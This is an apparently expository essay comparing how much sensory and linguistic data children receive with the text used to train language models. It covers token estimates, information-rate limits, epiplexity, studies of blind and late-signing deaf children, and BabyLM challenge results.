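Most AI systems that handle several kinds of data convert images, sound and even robot actions into tokens before a language model processes them, as Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain. This suggests another way to compare a childhood with a text corpus. Suppose someone records everything a child sees in 16,000 waking hours, keeps one frame per second, and lays a grid of 16 by 16 squares over each frame, with one token per square:

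$$57.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{frames} \times 256\ \text{tokens per frame} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 15 billion tokens, about 2,000 times fewer than the 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text. The childhood data is slightly larger than the text in bytes but much smaller in tokens, because each visual token stands for almost 8,000 bytes of nerve signal and each text token stands for 3 bytes.

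Other assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. Branwen's range of a few hundred to a thousand tokens per image allows for more detail than a 16 by 16 grid. LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that people process about ten images per second and have seen about a billion frames by the age of five. At ten frames per second and 1,000 tokens per frame, the four-year-old would have received 576 billion tokens, and the text would still be 52 times larger. To match the text, the child would need about 520,000 tokens per waking second.

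This example also explains why Patel and LeCun differ so much in their estimates of how much information the senses provide. Patel's estimate, in the billions of tokens, is close to the result of sampling video as in the first calculation. LeCun's bytes amount to trillions of tokens only if a visual token takes up as few bytes as a text token.

The token count is also biased, because it depends on what data a developer chooses to discard. A cup falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a video sampled at one frame per second can miss the fall entirely. Xie and Alanwar describe an image-compression system that keeps a caption and a coarse sketch of the data, and fits a realistic picture into 0.003 bits per pixel, or 3,000 bits for a million pixels. The system has to generate much of the detail that it didn't store. This may not matter for recognizing that there is a glass on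 the table, but it does for judging how full the glass is. LeCun's argument concerns physical knowledge like how full the glass is, so a token count that suits captioning may leave out some of the data he cares about most.

### The ten bits per second of behaviour

Zheng and Meister ask how much information people use when they act. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. At 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. The typist might hit a key slightly harder or blink between keystrokes, but this variation does not count because it does not change the text.

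Tasks with little or no movement give similar rates. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so the champion took in 11.8 bits per second. Record holders memorized strings of ones and zeros at 4.9 bits per second and a shuffled deck of cards at 17.7. Reading and recognizing objects are somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 50. Zheng and Meister take 10 bits per second as typical and contrast it with about 10<sup>9</sup> at the light-sensitive cells, so only one bit in a hundred million seems to affect what a person does.

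At a limit of 10 bits per second, someone who learned day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would have acquired at most 72 megabytes. At 1 bit per character and five characters per word, that is the information in 115 million words of English, close to the roughly 100 million words of a whole childhood. If the limit does apply to learning, a child's eyes supply at most about as much usable information as a childhood's worth of words, and comparing word counts is a much better guide to human efficiency than comparing sensory bytes.

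In published replies, researchers mostly accept the figure for deliberate thought but question how far it extends. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue, in a comment summarized by Xie and Alanwar, that the limit does not apply to unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In an interview with Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise described the result as a speed limit on conscious thoughts.

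This exception matters here because LeCun's argument relies on physical skills like walking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person can remove about the outcome of a given task with a given set of actions. A toddler learning to walk has no such set of actions, and must learn the slight differences in force and timing that Zheng and Meister treat as noise in a typist.

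A more basic problem with using the rate as a limit on learning is that the amount of information a decision conveys doesn't show how much data went into learning to make it. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves conveys 5 bits, whether he has studied ten games or ten thousand. A language model trained on trillions of tokens conveys at most 1 bit when it answers a yes-or-no question.

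Zheng and Meister anticipate the objection that people learn a lot unconsciously, and answer it with an experiment on kittens. Raising the kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other simple statistics of natural scenes, such as how often each colour occurs, also take only a few bits to describe. They are much the same across the visual field, so the brain need not learn them separately for each part.

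The calculation is sound for edges, which are an easy case. It assumes that the kitten's brain already represents angles and only has to adjust how common each one is. Learning to recognize a grandmother, or to judge whether a tower of blocks will topple, requires much more than that. Zheng and Meister compare the brain's economy to that of convolutional networks, which reuse the same small detectors across an image, but these networks still have to learn millions of parameters to recognize objects. The limit of 10 bits per second is convincing as a description of deliberate action, but much less convincing as a limit on what a child can learn from four years of looking.

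### A measure of learnable structure

A better measure would give a low score to the wall, which is too predictable, and to static, which is too random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one. They imagine describing a dataset $X$ in two parts: a program $P$ that captures its patterns, and the extra bits needed to specify the data exactly, given the program. The program has to run within a time limit $T$. The best program is the one that makes the whole description shortest:

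$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit, $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits, and $P(X)$ is the probability that program assigns to the data. $S_T$, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. $H_T$ measures what still looks random to that learner.

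The wall has low $H_T$ and low epiplexity, because a short program predicts it well. Static has high $H_T$ but almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats every pixel as random. A kitchen should have plenty of both. Finzi and colleagues found the same three cases in an experiment with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything, and with another they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving slowly as they discovered more patterns, and that rule's data had by far the most epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and the datasets were the same size.

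To estimate epiplexity in practice, one can watch a model's loss fall during training. If the loss on the $i$-th piece of new data $Z_i$ is $\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)$, and $P_M$ is the finished model, then

$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big)$$

The shortcut estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is large when a model keeps improving for a long time, which means it has taken in a lot of structure, and small when the loss drops at once or never drops. Finzi and colleagues admit that this shortcut is not rigorous. They also use a slower method, in which a student model learns from data that a teacher model generates. The shortcut usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

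Finzi and colleagues used the slower method to compare web text, records of chess games and small photographs, with models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random detail such as exact pixel values. They then extrapolated to a trillion tokens of each kind of data and roughly the computing power used to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Language again had the most epiplexity. Video had less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat much of the same content.

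These results support Branwen's objection. Token for token, a model of this kind learns more from text than from pictures, and the repetition in video reduces what it can learn further. A large amount of data does not make up for this in proportion. The extrapolation uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. In the formula, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks as $(D/D_0)^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens and $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants for the type of data. With unlimited computation, the area above the final loss is

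$$\int_0^{D}\left[\left(\frac{x}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta} - \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta}\right]dx = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{\,1-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ were 0.3, ten times as much data would yield only five times as much structure, even if all of it were new.

Epiplexity depends on the learner, so LeCun could reasonably dispute the low score for images. These models had to predict the images in full detail, which he has long considered the wrong task. One result supports his view. Epiplexity rose significantly when Finzi and colleagues replaced raw pixels with tokens that each summarize a patch of the image, probably because the models could concentrate on larger structures.

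Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the position is hard, and the models that had to do this acquired more epiplexity. After further training, they did as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. How much a learner gets from a stream therefore depends on what it has to predict, and byte and token counts don't reflect this.

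Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. Text could therefore score higher than anything a child sees and still contain too little information about how to carry a full glass across a room.

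## Do people without sight or hearing learn less?

If the volume of data reaching a child's eyes explained human intelligence, people born blind should fall far short of it. Byrnes, Gwern Branwen and Dwarkesh Patel all say that they don't, and take this as evidence against the sensory-byte comparison. Put together, their argument runs:

1. Nearly all the data that reaches the brain through the senses is visual.
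2. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data.
3. Their general intelligence is normal.
4. Therefore the volume of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent.

Byrnes thinks that any chart comparing human data with training data should also include blind and deafblind people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen says that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but do much worse at language tasks. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading become generally intelligent on far fewer than his 200 million tokens, though he doesn't estimate how many. But signed conversation is also language, so a deaf child in a signing family may not take in much less language than a hearing child.

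How strong the argument is depends on the first premise. If Byrnes's unchecked figure of 99% is right, a blind four-year-old has received at most 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, and LeCun's text corpus is 77 times larger. But by LeCun's estimates for touch and hearing, blindness removes just over a third of a child's data, and the rest is larger than the text corpus. His published total excludes touch and hearing, so by that count a totally blind child has received no data.

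None of the three writers cites a study for the third premise. The best evidence is about what blind people know and how they use language, not their general intelligence. There is even less evidence on deafblind people, and Byrnes simply asserts that they are about as smart as everyone else. The best-known example, Helen Keller, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By then, at the rate LeCun now uses, her eyes had delivered about 4.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, half as much as his text corpus.

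### Learning words without sight

In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) studied 40 children aged 7 to 57 months who had been blind from birth. Parents used a standard checklist to mark the words their child said. The researchers used data from 6,574 sighted children to find the age at which a typical one says that many words. A blind 30-month-old who said 300 words, for example, had the vocabulary of a typical sighted 25-month-old and so counted as five months behind.

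On average, the blind children were about seven months behind the typical sighted child. They ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind, and about a fifth were ahead. The delay grew by about two weeks for every month of age, so these children showed no sign of catching up. Some of that increase may come from the measure itself, since a one-year-old cannot be 18 months behind.

A seven-month delay is long for children who averaged two years old, so sight clearly helps. But it may help in ways that have little to do with how much data it supplies. A blind infant cannot see which object a parent is looking at while naming it, information that amounts to only 3 bits when there are eight toys to choose from. Blind infants also don't reach for objects that make a noise until 8 to 12 months, long after sighted infants start reaching for things they see.

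Some of the delay could come from the conditions that caused the blindness. Children whose condition affected the central nervous system were 12 months behind on average, compared with 4 months for those whose condition affected only the eyes, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

The researchers reasonably left out children with diagnosed cognitive or developmental delays, because blindness at birth often comes with syndromes that affect much more than sight. But this could also have excluded children whom the lack of sight itself had held back. That matters less for the argument against bytes, because a few clear cases of intelligent people born blind are enough to show that people don't need visual data to become intelligent.

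A second study, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025), looked at which words are harder to learn without sight. It compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The odds of saying a highly visual word, such as "blue" or "see", were seven times higher for the sighted children. The two groups did not differ on words for sounds or on abstract words like "tomorrow".

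Branwen's remark about language tasks does not hold for blind adults. According to the vocabulary study, they do as well as sighted adults on many such tasks and process language faster on some. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that they may even understand grammatically difficult sentences better. One proposed reason is that brain areas normally used for vision respond to language in people born blind, which gives them extra processing capacity. If so, a blind person may partly make up for missing data by doing more processing on the data they have.

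### When language comes late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, whose speech they can hear only partly or not at all. Campbell, Davis and colleagues also studied two groups of deaf children whose access to language was delayed. In the first group, 20 children had received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, at an average age of 15 months. In the second, 36 children had begun learning American Sign Language (ASL) from their hearing parents between 6 and 42 months of age. The researchers matched each child with two others who had about the same vocabulary but full access to language from birth.

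| Group | Average age (months) | Average time with language (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with implants | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Hearing, same vocabulary | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Deaf, late ASL | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| Deaf, ASL from birth, similar vocabulary | 25.7 | 25.7 |

The late learners were about a year older than children with the same vocabulary. They could see throughout that extra year, and at LeCun's current rate their eyes delivered around 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, a third the size of his text corpus. Once they had access to language, they needed only about three months less exposure to reach the same vocabulary, and that difference was not statistically significant. They should have learned words much faster if seeing the world gave children a big head start on language. The comparison may understate the value of sight, because implants transmit speech imperfectly and the hearing parents were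 still learning to sign.

When the researchers pooled the spoken and signed groups and adjusted for age, children with early access to language had 6.4 times the odds of producing a given word. In the signing groups alone, the difference was not significant. The researchers cite other work linking access to spoken or signed language before six months with better language skills later. Their own data stop at age five, so the study can't show how long the harm from late access lasts.

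Language makes up a tiny share of the bytes a child receives. Frank's upper estimate of 40 million words by the age of three is about 160 megabytes of text, two millionths of what LeCun would count from the eyes over the same period. Yet in these studies, children with late access to language were about a year behind in vocabulary, while blind children were seven months behind on average. Vocabulary tests favour language, since no child can learn to say a word without encountering it. Even so, the number of bytes in a stream is a poor guide to how much a child loses without it.

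### What blind children still have

Blind children still touch things, move around, and talk with people who respond to them. They also inherit brains that evolved in animals with sight. The argument therefore counts against the importance of the volume of visual data, but it is much weaker evidence about the role of bodily experience. LeCun thinks people learn by watching and acting. A blind child can still learn by acting, but a model trained only on text can't learn in either way.

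*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study published in October 2025, suggests that handling things matters. Blind and sighted people produced silent gestures for words. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people can handle. For example, people in both groups might begin their gesture for "banana" by pretending to peel one.

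Branwen doubts the bodily explanation too. He points out that training models on robot data has not improved them at other tasks, whereas robots have gained a great deal from models that never had a body. This is good evidence about current models and robot data, but weaker evidence about children, who choose their own actions and see the results straight away.

### What blind people learn from talk

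Research since the 1980s has mostly contradicted John Locke's view that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes a blind four-year-old who held out her hands when told to "look". When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She had learned that looking meant something different for her than for her mother.

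Bedny and colleagues then tested how detailed such knowledge is in adults. They had 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people each rate about 2,000 pairs of verbs, such as "peek" and "stare", for similarity in meaning. They compared each group's average ratings with those of a separate sighted group, using a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For verbs of looking, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", it was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups distinguished bright light from dim and steady light from flickering.

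The blind participants might have learned only which words tend to appear together. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when they reason about sentences with these verbs. Even if they had, the result would be encouraging for learning from text, because language models also learn from which words appear together.

Verbs for seeing are easier to learn from talk than what animals look like, because people use these verbs constantly and in revealing contexts. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 blind and 20 sighted people sort cards with the names of 30 animals. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put flamingos with pigs because both are pink, while blind participants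 formed no such groups. Blind participants also made fewer size distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups ranked elephants above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows.

Kim and colleagues conclude from this pattern that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can work out that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird, but can't work out in the same way that a flamingo is pink. If blind participants had learned mainly by memorizing descriptions, they should have known colour best, because it was the feature that sighted participants found easiest to put into words.

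Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. A likely reason is that sighted people seldom mention what everyone around them can see. LeCun makes the same complaint about text, and it seems justified here.

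Talk is better at conveying how colour works in general. According to the National Eye Institute, blind people understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In an older study described in The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, blind participants had nearly the same ideas as sighted people about which colours are similar. They said they had learned these from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

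### What models recover from text

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and OpenAI's GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, bright colours helped one object serve its purpose and either made no difference to the other or hindered it.

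Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a larger sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. On the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted group's (0.23). Blind participants explained their answers by what the object was for, for instance that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but it also referred to manuals it had "seen", so its explanations are weak evidence of how it produced its answers.

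It is also unclear whether this tested learning from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions that human raters received. Some scales covered how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others covered how much people experience the thing it names, such as a flower, by smelling it or by moving their torso. For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases where they found no such shortfall.

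| Type of scale | No shortfall found | Cases tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 | 28 | 57% |
| Senses | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Movement | 2 | 20 | 10% |

LeCun would predict roughly this pattern, in which text conveys emotion well, the senses poorly and movement worst of all. Xu and colleagues also found that models with visual training matched people better on scales related to vision. But GPT-4 had all six of the successes on the senses and movement. Gemini, which they also class as visually trained, had none, so images can't be the whole explanation. The ratings also don't test physical prediction, since a model could rate "juggling" correctly for hand movement without being able to predict where the balls will land.

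Later work suggests that such tests underestimate what models know. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of how strongly words relate to sight had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.08), even though the model can process images. The researchers then fine-tuned it, training it further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. Using 1,572 words, they compared which words the model and people treated as similar in their links to the senses and movement. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72.

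A few thousand ratings cannot contain the sensory details of words outside the training set. The model must already have had much of the relevant information, and fine-tuning taught it to express this as ratings. Results across languages support this explanation, since training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The model also improved on movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped very little, so the gain depended heavily on practice at the rating task.

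*The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 recent models to list properties of abstract concepts, a less guided task than giving ratings. It repeated two experiments in which people's answers often referred to bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers consistently differed widely from people's. However, the researchers found evidence of features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. Models may therefore have learned more about these things than their open-ended answers show.

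## How do language models fare on as many words as a child hears?

Blind children and deaf children who learn language late show what happens when part of a child's data is missing. Researchers can also train a language model on only as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. If the model matches people at some skill, language models don't need trillions of tokens to learn that skill, though they may need them for other things.

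### How many words a child hears

The estimate in *Once Upon a Time*, 100 million to a billion words by the age of thirteen, is an extrapolation from recordings that 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area made between 2006 and 2009. Children aged 2 to 48 months wore a recorder in a pocket for whole days, and software estimated how many words adults spoke near them. In 70 hours of recordings that people also transcribed, the software's count was 2% too low on average. The count included speech the children merely overheard, but not television or other children's speech.

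After the first few months, the children heard about 12,600 adult words in a twelve-hour day, and this hardly changed as they grew older. At that rate, a child hears 18 million words by the age of four and 60 million by thirteen. A child who also reads 10 million words a year from the age of nine would reach 100 million by thirteen, so the usual round figure is reasonable. The upper end of the range is unreasonable, because to hear a billion words by thirteen, a child would have to listen to almost 300 words a minute for twelve hours every day.

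*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range. Children in the most talkative surroundings hear about a million words a month, and those in the least talkative hear about 100,000. By age five, they have heard between 6 million and 60 million words. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have read or heard 400 million words, while one who cannot read might have heard 30 million.

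In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of eighteen, or about 280 million tokens. Patel's figure of 200 million tokens is a little low on this assumption, probably because he counts each word as one token. His hourly rate is about twice the rate in the Denver recordings, but it also covers reading. The total is accurate to within a factor of two or three.

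His ratio of close to a million holds only for training sets near the top of his range, and it depends on the person's age. The table divides the sizes of several training sets by his 200 million tokens for an adult and by the roughly 25 million that a four-year-old in the Denver recordings would have heard.

| Training set | Tokens | Ratio to an adult | Ratio to a four-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
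| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.5 trillion | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Patel's range, low end | 10 trillion | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 | 590,000 |
| LeCun's 2026 figure | 30 trillion | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| A model on 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 500,000 | 4 million |

A ratio of a million is about right for a recent model compared with a four-year-old. For an adult, even the low end of Patel's range is a large enough gap for his argument. But by LeCun's figure, the ratio has grown 60-fold since GPT-3, while people have stayed the same. The ratio therefore partly reflects how much text developers choose to use, and only experiments with less text can show how much a model needs.

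### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, the organizers of the BabyLM challenge have invited researchers to train the best language model they can on a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. Entrants may choose their own text, but the organizers also supply a corpus. The 100-million-word version has 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

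The challenge's best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled judgments score 96%.

Other tests check whether a model can tell plausible events from implausible ones, or keep track of what is in a box after someone moves things around. A group of tests called GLUE requires further training on tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The organizers have also added comparisons with human reading times and the ages at which children learn words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which include questions about physical common sense, the kind of knowledge LeCun thinks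 text lacks.

The winning systems have mostly changed the structure of the network or what it has to predict:

- The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, lets each layer of the network use a weighted mixture of all the layers before it.
- The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trains one network on two tasks, predicting the next token and filling in hidden tokens from the words on both sides.
- In 2025, the winner on 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text from which many tokens are missing. On 10 million words, the winner concentrated its practice on the tokens it found hardest to predict.

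These are the winners on language tasks. In 2025, the organizers gave separate prizes for resemblance to people.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline, and its best version trained on 100 million words beat that year's winner, averaging 63.0 on the language tasks against 58.4. On 10 million words, the winner beat the best baseline by one point. The organizers had also begun limiting models to ten passes through the text, because more passes had improved scores the year before and favoured teams with more computing power.

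Even with this limit, a model in the larger track can see a billion words, counting repeats. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that a child hears each sentence only once. They point out that the organizers gave no evidence for their argument that people can keep learning from their memories of language. Ten exact repetitions do seem to assume a better memory than a child has.

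*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announces a 2026 track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the leaderboard on 6 May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. It also presents a French model that scored 85.97%, but the scores are not directly comparable because each language has its own test. The English score is below the 86% that GPT-BERT reached in 2024, when models could train on the text any number of times.

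*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarize the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network that reads text letter by letter, this raised their score 11 points above the baseline. The result is useful for engineering but is weak evidence about learning from a child's input, because the language model that rewrote the corpus had been trained on far more text.

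A similar problem affects the result in *Once Upon a Time*, which won the 2025 track for learning by interaction. A small model generated 331,200 short stories, and a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. A model trained on 90 million words of ordinary text, plus 1 million words during this feedback, told better stories than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The researchers conclude that a million words of interaction had the same effect as 410 million words of pretraining.

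But the same Llama model gave the feedback and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning its preferences. Llama 3.1 had also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its scores pass on some of what it learned from them. Teaching this way isn't unfair, since parents also know more than their children, but the result depends on more data than the million words.

### Adding pictures and starting with easy sentences

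Children have sights and simple early speech to learn from, and language models lack both. BabyLM entrants have tried to supply them, with little success.

For the track with pictures, the organizers replaced half of the text with captions for 2.9 million images. No entry beat the organizers' own models in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on tests that involve images, compared with 49.7 for the organizers' models. On language tasks, the better of the organizers' models averaged 55.8, almost the same as the 55.4 of GPT-2, a simple design from 2019 that was trained on text alone.

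This is only weak evidence that sight does not help with language. The picture models were trained on half as much ordinary text, and their images were processed by a separate vision network that stayed fixed during training. Charpentier and colleagues accept that this arrangement may have limited the models. Captioned photographs are also very different from what a child sees, and models trained on video from children's head cameras are a closer test.

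Curriculum learning, which orders the training material from easy to hard, was the most popular approach in 2025. Entrants have ranked sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but these rankings have not consistently improved scores. Methods that choose the next training material based on the model's progress have worked better. Still, a small model trained with a curriculum was among the top entries in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a separate contest with 18 teams.

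If children learned from so few words mainly because they heard short sentences first, models should also gain from seeing short sentences first. Simple orderings of the training text have failed to produce that gain, which rules out this explanation of the word gap.

### How much grammar a model learns

In their September 2026 retrospective, Bazin and colleagues compare published grammar scores for models trained on different amounts of text. MiniBERTa, a small model trained on Wikipedia and books, scored 59% on the BLiMP grammar benchmark after a million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million. The first tenfold increase in text added 14 points and the second only 7.

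| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% |

The design of the model can matter as much as the amount of text. ELC-BERT, trained on 10 million words, did as well as MiniBERTa trained on 100 million, and better than GPT-2. The retrospective gives GPT-BERT's score as 86% when trained on 100 million words, but inconsistently gives both 81% and 71% for 10 million.

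According to Charpentier and colleagues, some BabyLM models do about as well on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence, as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on trillions of tokens. Llama read tens of thousands of times more text, but nearly all of the extra text was unnecessary for the grammar this test covers. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the full ratio of a model's words to a child's to measure how wasteful the learning algorithm is.

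BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, though, and models do much worse on the harder ones that linguists use to argue that children need innate knowledge of grammar. One example is turning "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question. The correct form moves the main verb's "does" to the front: "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would wrongly begin with "Doesn't". After training on almost 10 million words of conversation with children, one model preferred the correct opening only 26% of the time, and another 15%.

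GPT-2 scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 sentence pairs about constructions like these, after training on 10 million words of text meant to resemble a child's input. After 50 million words it scored 69%, but it still did barely better than guessing on questions. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. They conclude that the models' results don't settle whether grammar can be learned from a child's input without innate knowledge.

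Child-directed speech did not help consistently. GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from Wikipedia or conversation with children, and the result was the same on a test limited to words children often hear. But on PoSH-Bench, the child-like text beat Wikipedia by 16 points at 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent benefit as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. That is plausible, but a transcript also leaves out much of what could make such speech useful to a child, including tone of voice, gestures and the objects the parent is talking about.

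### Knowledge and flexible use

*Baby Scale* tested what language models can learn from the speech in a single home. The researchers transcribed speech from 20 English-speaking homes, recorded by cameras that children wore between the ages of 6 and 36 months. They trained separate models on each family's transcripts and others on all the transcripts together. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT and repeated every experiment five times. They also removed test questions containing any word that did not occur in the transcripts.

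The table gives the results for the larger GPT-2. On every test except word similarity, guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Average single family (142,000 tokens) | All families (2.8 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Word similarity (correlation with people) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Properties of things | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| World knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

With more data, the models' grammar improved clearly, their grasp of word meaning improved slightly, and their world knowledge did not improve at all. The last result is limited evidence against the models, because even the combined transcripts amount to only about seven months of speech at the rate in the Denver recordings, and the largest single family's to less than two. The study therefore shows which skills appear first, but it can't show what three full years of speech could teach.

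More data improves scores slowly. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, scores on the same world-knowledge test stayed below 60% even with 100 million words. *Baby Scale* also reports models trained on up to 200 million words of dialogue that GPT-4 wrote to imitate conversations with children. These models improved steadily on all four tests, perhaps because the content of GPT-4's dialogues is more varied than that of everyday family talk.

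The content of the speech mattered as well as the amount. Models trained on similar amounts of data from different families scored several points apart. The best predictors of a model's score included how strongly neighbouring words depended on one another and how varied the grammatical patterns were. But the models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learn each word no better than a simple count of how often the word occurs.

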